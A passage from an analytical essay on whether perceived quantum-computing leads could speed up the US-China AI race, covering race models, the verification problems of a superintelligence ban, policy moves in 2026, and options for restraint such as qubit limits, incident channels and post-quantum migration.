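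That threshold depends on the assumed payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to believe its rival was at least 50% likely to hold back. A perceived quantum lead could discourage restraint by making the rival seem either less trustworthy or better able to exploit the other side's restraint.

Another of their examples shows how a belief alone could start a race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. If Washington had put China's chance at 5% until a report of a Chinese quantum breakthrough raised its estimate to 20%, it would switch from waiting to racing, even if the report was false or had nothing to do with China's progress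 in AI.

In their account, an American project gives the United States little lead if rivals can steal its results by spying, but rivals may attack the project if they can't. On this reasoning, post-quantum cryptography could make an attack slightly more likely by closing one way to steal. That is a poor argument for leaving it out, because doing so would also expose the developer's users and everyone else.

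Verification is the hardest part of Katzke and Futerman's proposal. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI work, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND collection that civilian and military uses of AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look at trade and military secrets to find a violation. Vaynman and Volpe have the better case as long as the most capable systems are commercial products, because a forbidden training run could look like work on the next product.

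### What governments and companies did in 2026

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the AI race. The following year, the heads of some leading AI companies asked for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed managing.

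Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI promised to match this. Amodei's other two proposals depend on rivals taking part. This difference fits the race models, in which a team that slows down alone risks losing, but it could also be because admitting evaluators is easier than negotiating with competitors.

President Trump refused to slow AI development. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he had said days earlier that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". In the same week, however, his government agreed to talk to China, its main rival. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November.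 Two governments can keep competing while they talk, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades.

No published source appears to tie any of these decisions to quantum computing, and neither the race models nor the two strategy papers base their arguments on it. There is therefore no documented example of a perceived quantum lead resulting in a faster AI programme. This doesn't prove that quantum fears had no influence, because governments often keep their reasons secret and no state is known to have a codebreaking machine.

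The closest test came in December, when AI discoveries raised fears about encryption. Governments and companies publicly called for faster migration rather than faster AI development. Unconfirmed reports said the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. If it did, the fear led a government to slow down one kind of AI work. But the discoveries came from American companies, and the US government might have reacted differently to a Chinese discovery.

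### Proposals for restraint in quantum competition

*Quantum technology competition must not become an arms race* (Messmer, Shires and van Rij, 2023) warned that rivalry between major powers threatened progress in the field. Just Security urges governments to race "with" others instead of against them. Both phrases leave open what a government should give up and how anyone would check. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (Ferrazzini, 2025) lists what diplomats had done by the end of 2025. NATO adopted a quantum strategy in January 2024, and the G7 agreed in June 2025 to set up a working group. United Nations officials had discussed what quantum technology means for arms control, but formal agreements were still at an early stage. NATO and the G7 don't include China, so their work may help allies cooperate but can't restrain the main competitor.

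A treaty could limit quantum computers to, for example, 500 logical qubits. Researchers could still do some useful science with such a machine, and today's best designs for breaking elliptic curves need more than twice as many qubits. But better algorithms might lower that requirement, and chemists would soon want larger machines. Inspectors would also have to count logical qubits inside secret laboratories. The difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe describe for AI applies here too, because the same quantum computer can be used for both chemistry and codebreaking.

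States could instead limit what they do with quantum computers. They could promise not to decrypt a rival's messages, but this would be almost useless because the rival can't tell whether anyone is keeping the promise. A promise not to forge the digital signatures used by hospital equipment, power grids or nuclear command systems would be more useful, because forgery leaves traces. A state that suffered an attack could show the others that it had happened, though it might not be able to prove who was responsible.

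The new US–China channel for AI incidents could also handle alarms about quantum codebreaking. Suppose a forged software update shuts down a Chinese power station during a crisis. Beijing could ask Washington about it before deciding how to respond, and American experts could help establish whether the attacker had broken the signing key or stolen it. A denial from Washington would not settle the matter, since a guilty government would also deny involvement. The channel would work better for false alarms that both sides can check, such as a claim that someone has factored an RSA-2048 number.

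A further step would be a bargain between the leader and the laggard. *The IAEA Solution* analyses agreements in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of work. These agreements need no outside enforcer as long as both sides gain more by keeping them than by breaking them. When the rewards for winning are high, this holds only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. In a quantum version, the laggard might get access to American quantum computers for chemistry in return for a promise not to build one for codebreaking. Such a bargain would be hard to arrange while nobody knows the size of the gap, and the promise would be as hard to check as a limit on qubits.

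Helping other countries migrate avoids most of these problems. It reduces what anyone can gain from a codebreaking machine, and it works even if a rival cheats, because ML-KEM's protection doesn't depend on the rival keeping its promises. Just Security recommends international cooperation on migration because countries depend on each other's digital infrastructure. Governments could share free software, test equipment for banks and hospitals, and publish the results of attacks on each other's proposed standards.

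Intelligence agencies have a reason to resist, since they can no longer read a foreign network once it migrates. China and the United States may also distrust each other's algorithms, but they would not have to adopt the same one. A bank that deals with both countries could use a hybrid of an American algorithm and a Chinese one.
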